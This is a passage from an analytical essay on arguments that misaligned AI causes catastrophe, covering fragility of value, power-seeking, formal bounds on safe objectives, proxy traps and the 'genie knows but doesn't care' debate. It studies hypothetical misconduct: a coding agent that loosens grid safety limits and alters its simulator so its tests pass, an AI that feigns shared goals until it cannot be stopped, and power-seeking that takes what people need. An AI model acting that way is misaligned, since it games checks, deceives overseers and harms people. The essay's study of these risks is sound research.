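Complexity alone does not make a small error disastrous. A map of a complicated coastline can leave out one inlet and still be a good map. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky further claims that leaving out a single component of human value can destroy nearly all of it. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. In another example, the missing component is contact with reality, and people spend eternity feeling that they have made discoveries and found love when they have done neither.

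Yudkowsky allows that some omissions would do less damage, but he is bolder in a remark that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He imagines an exact, thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and suggests that its value would fall rapidly if someone began to alter it.

The boredom example works only if none of the mind's other values requires variety. A mind that valued scientific discovery would have to keep looking for new things, since nobody can discover the same thing twice. A mind that valued seeing children grow up could not replay one afternoon for ever. The harm done by leaving out a value therefore depends partly on how far the remaining values make up for it.

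### Power and resources

The other route to disaster rests on instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro had argued for in 2008, before Bostrom. It depends little on how intricate human values are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for a failure in which an agent turns much of the universe within its reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. The machine that converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis is an example. Its objective is harmless, since a correct proof is just what mathematicians want, and the harm comes entirely from how the machine pursues it.

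This matters for the floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which are the lowest levels that attributes omitted from the objective can reach. The loss can be unlimited only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. A recommendation site can make its users miserable but cannot take away their food, whereas an agent that controls farmland, power stations and factories can. In practice, then, the floors depend on how much the agent controls, and if capable agents tend to acquire resources, the floors drop as capability grows.

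It is disputed whether artificial agents would tend to seek power. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers with a definition that does not mention the agent's goals. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He then asks what a maximiser would choose if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

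A random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. If the option widens the range of what the agent can do in every direction, as money might by improving the odds of any project, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as extra power, because an agent that survives can typically do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information also counts, because the agent can always ignore it.

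Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the argument often can't predict which option an agent will prefer in these cases. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the preferences of an agent with unknown goals. In a version of his example, there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because its chance of success is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3.

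The ambiguity matters much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every maximiser would find such power attractive, unless it expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would sacrifice too much. In a world of many strong rivals, where no agent has a realistic chance of such power and seeking it is dangerous, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do. The resources argument therefore applies much better to Bostrom's unrivalled superintelligence than to one AI among many.

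Seeking power also isn't the same as taking it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so much that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney also uses random goals to model ignorance, and does not claim that the goals of trained AIs are anything like random. The argument gives a good reason to expect that a dominant maximiser will take what people need if its open-ended objective gives people no weight. If the objective gives them some weight, the result depends on how it combines different goods.

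### When one good cannot replace another

In the earlier calculations, the true value of the recommendation site was the sum of revenue (A), engagement (B), diversity (C) and well-being (D), so a gain in one attribute made up for an equal loss in another. Suppose instead that the true value is the sum of their natural logarithms, while the system still maximises A + B. Each further unit of an attribute is then worth less than the one before, and the total falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero.

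| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0.1, 0.1 | 14.1 | 14.3 | −0.7 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0.01, 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.2 | −5.3 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | minus infinity |

Both measures are highest at the same state, and both have the same value at 7, 7, 1, 1 as at the starting point. After that, the plain sum falls to about 12 per cent below its starting value, while the logarithmic measure falls without limit. The measures differ even more if the designers leave out only well-being. The plain sum then rises from 16 to 17.3, but on the logarithmic measure the site is worse than at the start once well-being drops below about 0.25.

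Yudkowsky's boredom example treats variety as a good that no amount of pleasure can replace. Some goods are certainly like this, since nobody can make up for a lack of air by eating more. But a town that loses its second-best bakery can be compensated. The result also depends on how low each value can fall, not just on the formula. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below 1, the site ends at 7, 7, 1, 1, and even the logarithmic measure shows no loss since the start.

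The infinite loss is partly an artefact of using logarithms. Multiplying the four attributes together ranks all the states that have no zeros in the same order as adding their logarithms, but gives the final state a value of 0 instead of minus infinity. The two measures differ over gambles. Someone who took the logarithms literally would refuse any finite gain that carried even a tiny chance of the final state. People accept small risks even of their own deaths for finite gains, as when they cross a road. The sensible reading of fragility is that losing one essential good can destroy nearly all the value, which is a large enough loss for premise 3.

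### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is the most general attempt so far to prove that severe outcomes are the normal case. In its model, a designer's real preferences give every outcome a true score between −1 and 1, but the agent receives only a proxy for those scores. The agent learns how its environment works, including how likely each strategy is to produce each outcome, and takes the strategy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy scores only outcomes, so the theorems do not cover objectives that score actions.

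The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. A humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, useless but mostly harmless, because its behaviour contains no information about the world or about what anybody wants. The best average result from uninformed behaviour is the "contemporary value", roughly what people have before they deploy any AI. A superintelligent robot maximising an objective made of random numbers would rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored highest, which would probably look nothing like the world people know. The best average result from maximising an uninformed objective is the "primordial value", which, according to the paper, is probably close to zero. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its average true score falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines.

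Depending on the threshold, a catastrophe in this sense may mean only that people would have been better off without the agent, but the paper's example is more serious. A utility company puts a coding agent in charge of the software for a power grid and scores it on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. The company could forbid this trick once it had thought of it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list.

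Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The minimum is

(1/*a*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *t* is the safety threshold, and the baseline term *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The term *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

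With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket equals 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33. Dividing by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

| Attainability | Baseline term | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes |
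| One in a billion | 0.01 | 290 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes |

The minimum grows in direct proportion as attainability falls, but only slowly as the baseline falls. Cutting the baseline term by a factor of ten thousand less than quadruples the minimum.

The paper's simplified case explains both factors. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million boxes. After the designer has settled the proxy, one box is chosen at random, and the agent takes the outcome in that box with the highest proxy score. A proxy with no information would lead it to a safe outcome one time in a hundred. Because the designer doesn't know which box will be chosen, making the agent safe half the time requires a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in about half the boxes. Picking out a safe outcome in one box takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6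 bits. Doing so in half the boxes would take an average of 3.3 bits per box, but any half will do, which saves about one bit per box. The remaining 2.3 bits per box, times a million boxes, give the result of about 2.3 million bits.

The task is so large because it requires a contingency plan. Knowing one good future is no use if the agent turns out to be unable to reach it. The same simplified case also rests on an important assumption, that a random strategy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. The example of the robot that falls over makes this plausible, but the paper does not derive it.

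Theorem 3, the paper's Goldilocks' Law, deals with limited capability. The agent begins with an equal probability of using each of the best uninformed strategies, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from those probabilities. Developers use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its original version during further training. Suppose two such strategies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6 and proxy values of 0.45 and 0.55. With optimisation pressure set to 1, the agent chooses the better strategy about 52.5 per cent of the time, which raises the average true value from 0.5 to 0.505.

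The guaranteed gain may be as small as in this example, and a designer cannot use the theorem to find the level at which more pressure starts to do harm.

### What the theorems assume

The minimum of 290 kilobytes is about as much text as a short novel contains. If people supply the information by choosing between pairs of options, each choice provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is laborious but possible. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the designer would need 2.3 trillion choices, which is not feasible. Whether the designer can supply enough information therefore depends on the actual attainability. For the coding agent, the paper treats an outcome as the complete record of future requests, data and logs. A single record might take terabytes to specify, and the paper suggests that a contingency plan might need millions or billions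 of these records.

People don't specify their preferences one complete future at a time. Theorem 1 assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning how much people like one future provides no information about another that differs from it by a single line in a log file. This is plainly false of human preferences, as the paper acknowledges.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into classes. All the outcomes in a class have the same true score, and the scores of different classes are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable class. A class is easier to reach than any one of its members, so the minimum falls. If some class is attainable half the time, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about five.

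The paper argues that generalisation is nevertheless unlikely to help much. It considers the case in which each strategy leads to a definite outcome and all the outcomes in a class are equally attainable in any given environment, so that the class is no more attainable than a single member. The assumption of equal attainability seems far too strict for broad classes. In any particular environment, an agent might easily be able to keep the lights on but have no chance of producing most of the exact sequences of sensor readings in which the lights stay on.

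Yet "the lights stay on" is not a class in the theorem's sense either, because its members are not equally good. In some of them, the agent has taken over the company by force. Futures in the same class must not differ in any way that people care about. A safe objective may be quite short if human values divide possible futures into a manageable number of broad classes, but it must be enormous if small differences matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about which of these is true, so Theorem 2 makes their disagreement more precise without settling it.

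Other assumptions also favour the pessimistic result. The theorems assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want, although people's wants developed in this world, which can supply many of the things they want. The agent in Theorems 1 and 2 maximises the proxy perfectly, with full knowledge of its environment, so anyone who rejects premise 6 (maximiser) can accept the mathematics but still reject the prediction. The paper notes that developers commonly stop training early and then deploy a system that is not explicitly optimising any such objective. It leaves for later work whether that system would still behave as if it were.

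The designer also has to supply the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. In practice, people could correct the agent as they watched it, the agent could ask about cases it was unsure of, and it could learn what people want from its surroundings. The paper recommends studying all three. Any of them would give the agent information over time, so the designer would need a plan only for the box that came up, not for a million boxes. This helps as long as the agent accepts correction.

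### Mistaking means for ends

Complete objectives can also go badly wrong. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in which the proxy leaves nothing out and is almost exactly right. They later wrote *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

Their agent moves among three states. It spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, which earns −1 per turn. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward and returns it to the common state. If the reward is 100 and each attempt to reach the intermediate state has a one in a hundred chance of success, a full circuit takes 102 turns on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per turn. Staying in the intermediate state for ever earns −1 per turn, the worst result available.

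The step is unpleasant but valuable, because anyone there is about to reach the goal. The table gives each state's true reward, its value including future rewards (measured from the common state), and a proxy made of 97 per cent reward and 3 per cent value.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate step | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

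Under this proxy, going round the circuit earns 1.0 per turn and staying at the step earns 1.9, so a maximiser stays at the step for ever. The proxy's reward for the goal is almost exactly right, and its reward for the step is wrong by only about 3 points on a scale of 100, but the agent gains from the small error on every turn and can collect the large reward only rarely. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value will keep a maximiser at the step if the reward is large enough and the goal hard enough to reach.

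The confusion arises naturally when a system learns an objective from human choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may want to be healthy. A common training method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour. People consider where the behaviour is leading as well as what happens in the clip, but the method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves that link all the states, this method learns the value column instead of the reward column.

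Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns credit each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It never moves on to the longer periods that would cure the patient, because a cured patient would earn it no more credit.

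These results refute the idea that a nearly correct objective must produce a nearly correct result. They are weaker evidence of disaster. The proof covers only the three-state example, where "severe" means the lowest possible score, 1 point per turn below doing nothing. Somebody will notice and fix an agent stuck on a ladder. Premise 3 requires that the state in which the agent gets stuck be terrible for people, and that they be unable to get the agent out of it.

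### The case for partial credit

Carlsmith knows of no better formal argument for fragility than extremal Goodhart. If a wide enough search completely breaks the connection between a slightly wrong objective and the right one, the highest-scoring future will be no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would regard as worthless. Carlsmith says this is not "any kind of airtight argument". It needs an account of when and why the connection breaks, and the work by Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed errors provides one only under particular conditions. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's observation that the slight differences in Yudkowsky's examples are of a rather special kind. For example, removing consciousness from the future would change it greatly, even though this takes only a small change to a list of values.

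Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument may prove too much. Nothing in it is specific to machines, so it should also apply to two people whose values differ slightly. He grants that humans share bodies, genes and upbringing in ways that AIs do not, but says nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough to overcome the argument. Some of his friends would be content with perfect experiences that repeated for ever or had no connection to reality, which by Yudkowsky's standard would make them little better than paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that moral systems which agree about ordinary theft and charity recommend very different universes at the extreme, such as one with rats on heroin everywhere and one with endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

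Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, though someone could accept it and trust nobody but themselves with great power. He thinks a great many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to disaster even under extreme optimisation, and the question for AI is whether the errors in its values would be of that kind.

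The recommendation site suggests that wrong weights might be tolerable if the objective includes every attribute and has diminishing returns. True value is again measured logarithmically, with the site starting at 3.9 and able to reach 6.4, but this time the designers include all four attributes and get the weights wrong. If the proxy is a plain weighted sum that counts revenue and engagement ten times as heavily as diversity and well-being, the site ends at 3.2, slightly worse than it started. If the proxy also uses logarithms, with the same weights, the site ends at 5.3. The logarithms give each good diminishing returns, so the optimiser will not give up the last of one for a little more of another, even when the weights badly misstate their importance. With weights of a hundred to one, the logarithmic proxy still leaves the site at 3.2, whereas omitting well-being altogether destroys all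 the value.

The same reasoning applies to resources. If an agent cared even slightly about people, and valued a vast supply of matter only a little more than a large one, it could spare the earth and still achieve its other aims almost as well. On this view, the dangerous errors are omissions, and an objective learned from a broad sample of human judgements may be less likely to omit an essential good than one that somebody wrote quickly.

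However, partial credit requires the included goods to be the right ones. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces come from an objective in which "smiles" has its full weight but the word refers to something else. An AI could likewise give some weight to "people" or "well-being" but pursue something that only resembles them, and diminishing returns would then protect the imitation.

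## Whether an AI that knows what we meant would do it

Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation tend to come in series. If the programmers forbid his smile-making AI to paralyse people's faces into a grin, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls facial muscles. If they give up on smiles and ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes into their brains' pleasure centres. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the programmers' surprise to filters on human thinking. People who want to cheer someone up think of jokes and never consider paralysis, but a machine without those filters may find paralysis more efficient.

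A natural and good objection is that such an intelligent machine would know that this wasn't what we meant. To paralyse everyone's face, it would have to get past people who would do almost anything to prevent it, so it would need to predict what they would notice, what they would believe and when they would try to switch it off. A machine that can do all this can surely work out that nobody who asked for smiles wanted paralysis. The story seems to require a machine that understands people well enough to deceive them but not well enough to understand their instructions.

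Premise 4 (indifference) is meant to answer this. In a passage that Danaher quotes, Bostrom replies that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" but "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". Knowing the programmers' intentions would help it pretend to share them until it was too strong to stop, so better understanding would make it more dangerous. Danaher thinks that this kind of reply comes with "significant epistemic costs". For example, good behaviour would no longer be much evidence of good goals, because a machine that was biding its time would behave well too.

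Bostrom's reply works if an agent can know what we meant without having the goal of doing it. Critics have offered three different reasons to think that this can't happen, or usually won't.

### Misreading an instruction

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine that confused human pleasure with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also be confused about most other subtle things, and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat. He later added that the machine in this scenario knows that fallible people wrote its goal and hears them all protest that they made a mistake, yet acts as if its own conclusions could not be wrong. He called this assumption the doctrine of logical infallibility and considered it incoherent.

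In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of this charge, one participant replies that Yudkowsky's imagined AI is not certain of its conclusions. It listens to the protests, understands them, updates its beliefs and recognises that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. Its behaviour does not change, because nobody gave it the goal of doing what its programmers want.

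Loosemore treats the objective as a sentence that the machine has to interpret. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, it is the standard by which the machine ranks its options, and evidence cannot prove a standard false as it can a belief. The city council's machine could learn that the council values a disconnected complaints line at −40. It would still disconnect the line, because it ranks its options by how much it expects each to reduce complaints.

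MIRI's usual human example is contraception. In a passage that appears in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, MIRI's researchers point out that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. The example is a little too easy, because natural selection has no intentions and gives no instructions. A tax adviser is a closer parallel. She may know exactly what legislators meant by a tax relief for farmland, and use that knowledge to find land that qualifies without being farmed. But many people do follow the spirit of a rule once they understand it, so these cases show only that understanding a rule doesn't guarantee compliance, not how often the two go together.

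Loosemore's objection does hold for a machine whose makers have managed to give it the goal of doing what they mean. For that machine, reading an instruction perversely would be an ordinary mistake, and a cleverer machine with the same goal would make fewer of these mistakes. The obvious suggestion is to build such a machine.

Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, answered this suggestion in an essay whose title became a slogan for the whole premise, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His argument, part of which Barnett quotes, depends on the goal being written before the AI understands human values. The programmers must write it at the start, when they do not fully understand those values themselves and the young AI cannot explain them. Suppose they instruct the AI to replace its goal with a better one as soon as it understands ethics. They still have to define in code what counts as a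 better goal, and any error in that definition will guide the replacement. The mature AI could correct the error, but by then it is already pursuing what the programmers wrote and has no reason to do so.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Loosemore's critics can say that the machine understands everything but has another goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why it would never come to doubt that goal. They think the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two combine into a valid argument.

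Müller and Cannon use the Go program AlphaGo to show why instrumental intelligence might not be enough to make an AI dangerous. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but quite harmless, because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice things like its dependence on electricity, or that its opponent might take a bribe. They imagine an improved version, "AlphaGo+++", that does so. People who fear such a machine suppose that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that it can think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a mind able to widen its view that far should stop there. People go further, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that winning is not the point.

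Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can think all of these thoughts, but that considering a statement is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Another thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, this is false, and a clever Go machine will reject it. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well agree, but its goal is to win at Go, so it has no reason to act on that belief. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary therefore falls between believing something and having a motive to act on it.

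Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely lead to a new goal. A paperclip machine that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge that goal only by its effect on the number of paperclips, so it would normally keep its own. He allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

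Häggström himself points out a gap in this reply. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above paperclips, he answered that a machine that did so never really had paperclips as its final goal. This answer makes the claim true by definition, and it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

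Häggström's opponents would be right if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. Even then, people might not survive. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggests a compromise in which the superintelligence leaves the Milky Way to people.

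The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Many philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Dung, cites a 2020 survey in which 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted internalism or leaned towards it. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict how a clever agent will behave. He considers an amoralist, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy, who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such people can exist, but say that they are not making genuine moral judgements. Internalists would have to say the same of a superintelligence that explained why killing is wrong and then killed everyone,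 which Dung calls "not comforting".

Müller and Cannon can still point out that people reflect on their goals and change them. Dung suggests that the real human counterparts of an AI's final goal are drives, such as the drive for food or oxygen, which people do not revise. This seems weak, since hunger strikers override the drive for food and few people would say their lives serve it. Häggström thinks that people experiment with goals because they cannot see their own goals clearly. His closest human parallel to the paperclip machine is a heroin addict who robs his mother.

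But many addicts hate their addiction and try to give it up, because they also love their mothers. People often change their goals on reflection because some of those goals conflict. An AI with a single fixed goal would have no such conflict to resolve, whereas an AI with many conflicting goals might change a great deal. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore counts more against premise 6 (maximiser) than against premise 4.

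### Goals that the machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) uses perverse instantiation to challenge the paperclip story itself. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper, or normal clips once all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has become more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat. Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance but not all, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Bostrom's own proposals for giving an AI human values also rely on learning.

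Petersen thinks an agent could learn its final goals by seeking coherence, a good fit among its possible goals, its beliefs and its plans. Learning a final goal seems impossible because a learner needs some standard of success, and whatever standard it uses looks like its real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence has enough content to guide learning but is too formal to be a goal in its own right. People seem to learn final goals in roughly this way. For example, Scrooge's values change for the better when he comes to prefer good cheer to money.

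Petersen next argues that, because software can copy itself, an intelligent program will see no sharp line between a future version of itself and a descendant that carries on its goals. It will try to direct both towards what it wants now. It will also see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it towards what they wanted. The program can guess why its designers wanted paperclips, so it will make useful ones. The designers' goals are connected with those of other people. He thinks an agent that forms its own goals by looking for coherence among everybody's is already reasoning ethically.

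The backward step is the weak one in Petersen's argument. Petersen concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, and mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The argument therefore needs the machine to treat its predecessors' purposes as binding. A woman who inherits a vineyard may know exactly why her grandfather planted it, and may have grown up expecting to run it, but she can sell the land to a builder without being incoherent. Likewise, a rule that counts 20-nanometre clips is just as coherent as one that counts only useful clips. Vague goals have to be made precise somehow, but the designers' intentions are only one possible guide. Petersen's conclusion would be much more plausible for a machine built to treat those intentions as evidence about its own goal, but that machine would behave well because of its design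 and not just because of its intelligence.

Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument depends on about six claims, and six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely would have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. His argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to need no learning. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if programmers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly, and this goal were enough to get a superintelligence started.

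### What language models changed

In his argument about timing, Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to settle the goal before any machine understood what they wanted. Large language models reversed this order. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss happiness and cruelty sensibly, and usually understood what someone asking for help wanted, while it was still far too weak to take over anything. Developers could now, at least in principle, use a model's judgement of happiness as part of the objective instead of having to define happiness in a programming language.

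Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that giving an AI good goals is easier than they had thought. He distinguished between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult for a reliable verdict on whether an outcome is good, and an AI that acts to bring about what the function recommends. An AI that understands human values does not automatically provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he claimed that MIRI had also described creating such a function as difficult, and that GPT-4 was close to providing one at the level of an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

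Barnett's evidence includes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at anything like the cauldron task.

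Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the full complexity of human values has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well contain bearings, but friction in them is not the main reason nobody can build one. Barnett also quotes Soares, who recalled people saying that an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

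Both sides can find support in the older texts, sometimes on the same page. The MIRI agenda with the contraception example says that it is not enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", which is the distinction Yudkowsky draws. It then calls writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and proposes that machines learn them from data. So MIRI separated knowing from caring long before GPT-4, and Barnett is right that it also treated specification as a problem. The texts do not establish how much of the total difficulty MIRI assigned to specifying the intended goals and how much to making a system care about them.

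The clearer mistake was about when AI would come to understand language. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language before it could match people in general science. This matters because the case in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" against simply telling the AI to do what people mean relied on understanding arriving too late to be useful.

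MIRI's defenders objected that developers could always have consulted a human. A program that rings a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be very short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can judge enormous numbers of cases during training. That is an advantage, but the model's verdicts are still a proxy. A judge as reliable as an average person on ordinary cases may be badly wrong about the strange ones that a powerful search finds, which is the problem described under premise 2 (extremes). Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's own essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which refers to the judgements "you would make", implied a standard of human-level judgement. That is a reasonable reading, but a judge that met this standard would still make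 errors.

Barnett also thinks that language models are evidence about whether an AI would care what we meant. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might only predict human morality, or might be lying about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as one might expect a person's to. He adds that this does not immediately show that smarter-than-human AIs will be easy to align. A year after making his original argument, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point, that language models usually act on what users mean as well as understanding it. He added that the rigidly literal AI of the older thought experiments describes them poorly. This behaviour is good evidence that those models are not literal genies. Whether it reveals what they ultimately pursue depends on how training shapes motives, the subject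 of premise 7 (source).

### A dispute over one sentence

The order of events came up again in late 2025, in a discussion of John David Pressman's essay *Varieties of Doom*. Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs would probably understand what people meant by the goals they gave them before becoming superintelligent. To support his account of Bostrom's view, he cited the passage where Bostrom says that the AI "may indeed understand". Readers objected that Bostrom says the opposite in that passage of what Pressman claimed.

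Pressman replied that he meant understanding at an earlier moment, when the AI acquires its goal. If an AI ends up with a crude version of happiness as its goal, he argued, then the AI, or the process that built it, misunderstood the programmers at that moment, even if the finished superintelligence knows exactly what they meant. On this reading, when Bostrom writes in the next sentence that the AI's goal is not "to do what the programmers meant", he presupposes an earlier misunderstanding.

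The passage does not support that much, because it describes a superintelligence and does not cover what weaker systems might understand. Calling a badly specified goal a misunderstanding also uses the word too loosely, rather like saying that a computer misunderstood a programmer who made a typing error.

Other parts of the book support Pressman more. In lines that Petersen quotes, Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and memory register addresses. He says that coding a complete representation of human goals by hand "appears to be hopelessly out of reach". Bostrom evidently expected programmers to have no ready-made representation of happiness when they needed one. He may still have thought that a weaker AI could understand happiness, but in a form that nobody could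 extract and turn into a goal.

Pressman later argued more narrowly that developers can have good representations of concepts such as happiness available when training begins. He does not think this guarantees success, and he expects naive training against a language model's verdicts to give bad results. He thinks a problem that nobody knew how to solve even in principle is now "merely tricky".

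## Whether prohibitions or modest goals remove the problem

Even if an AI doesn't care what its makers meant, they can forbid the strategies they dislike, or set a goal so modest that it seems to give the AI no reason to do anything drastic. Premise 5 (patches) is that these repairs do not reliably remove the problem.

The city council could start by forbidding its machine to disconnect the complaints line. The machine then switches to the strategy with the next-highest score, the forty-page complaint form. If the council forbids that too, the machine sweeps the streets every day. These two prohibitions are enough only for a machine with five strategies to choose from. A machine that searches more widely might instead move the complaints office to a village with no bus service.

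### Banning one strategy at a time

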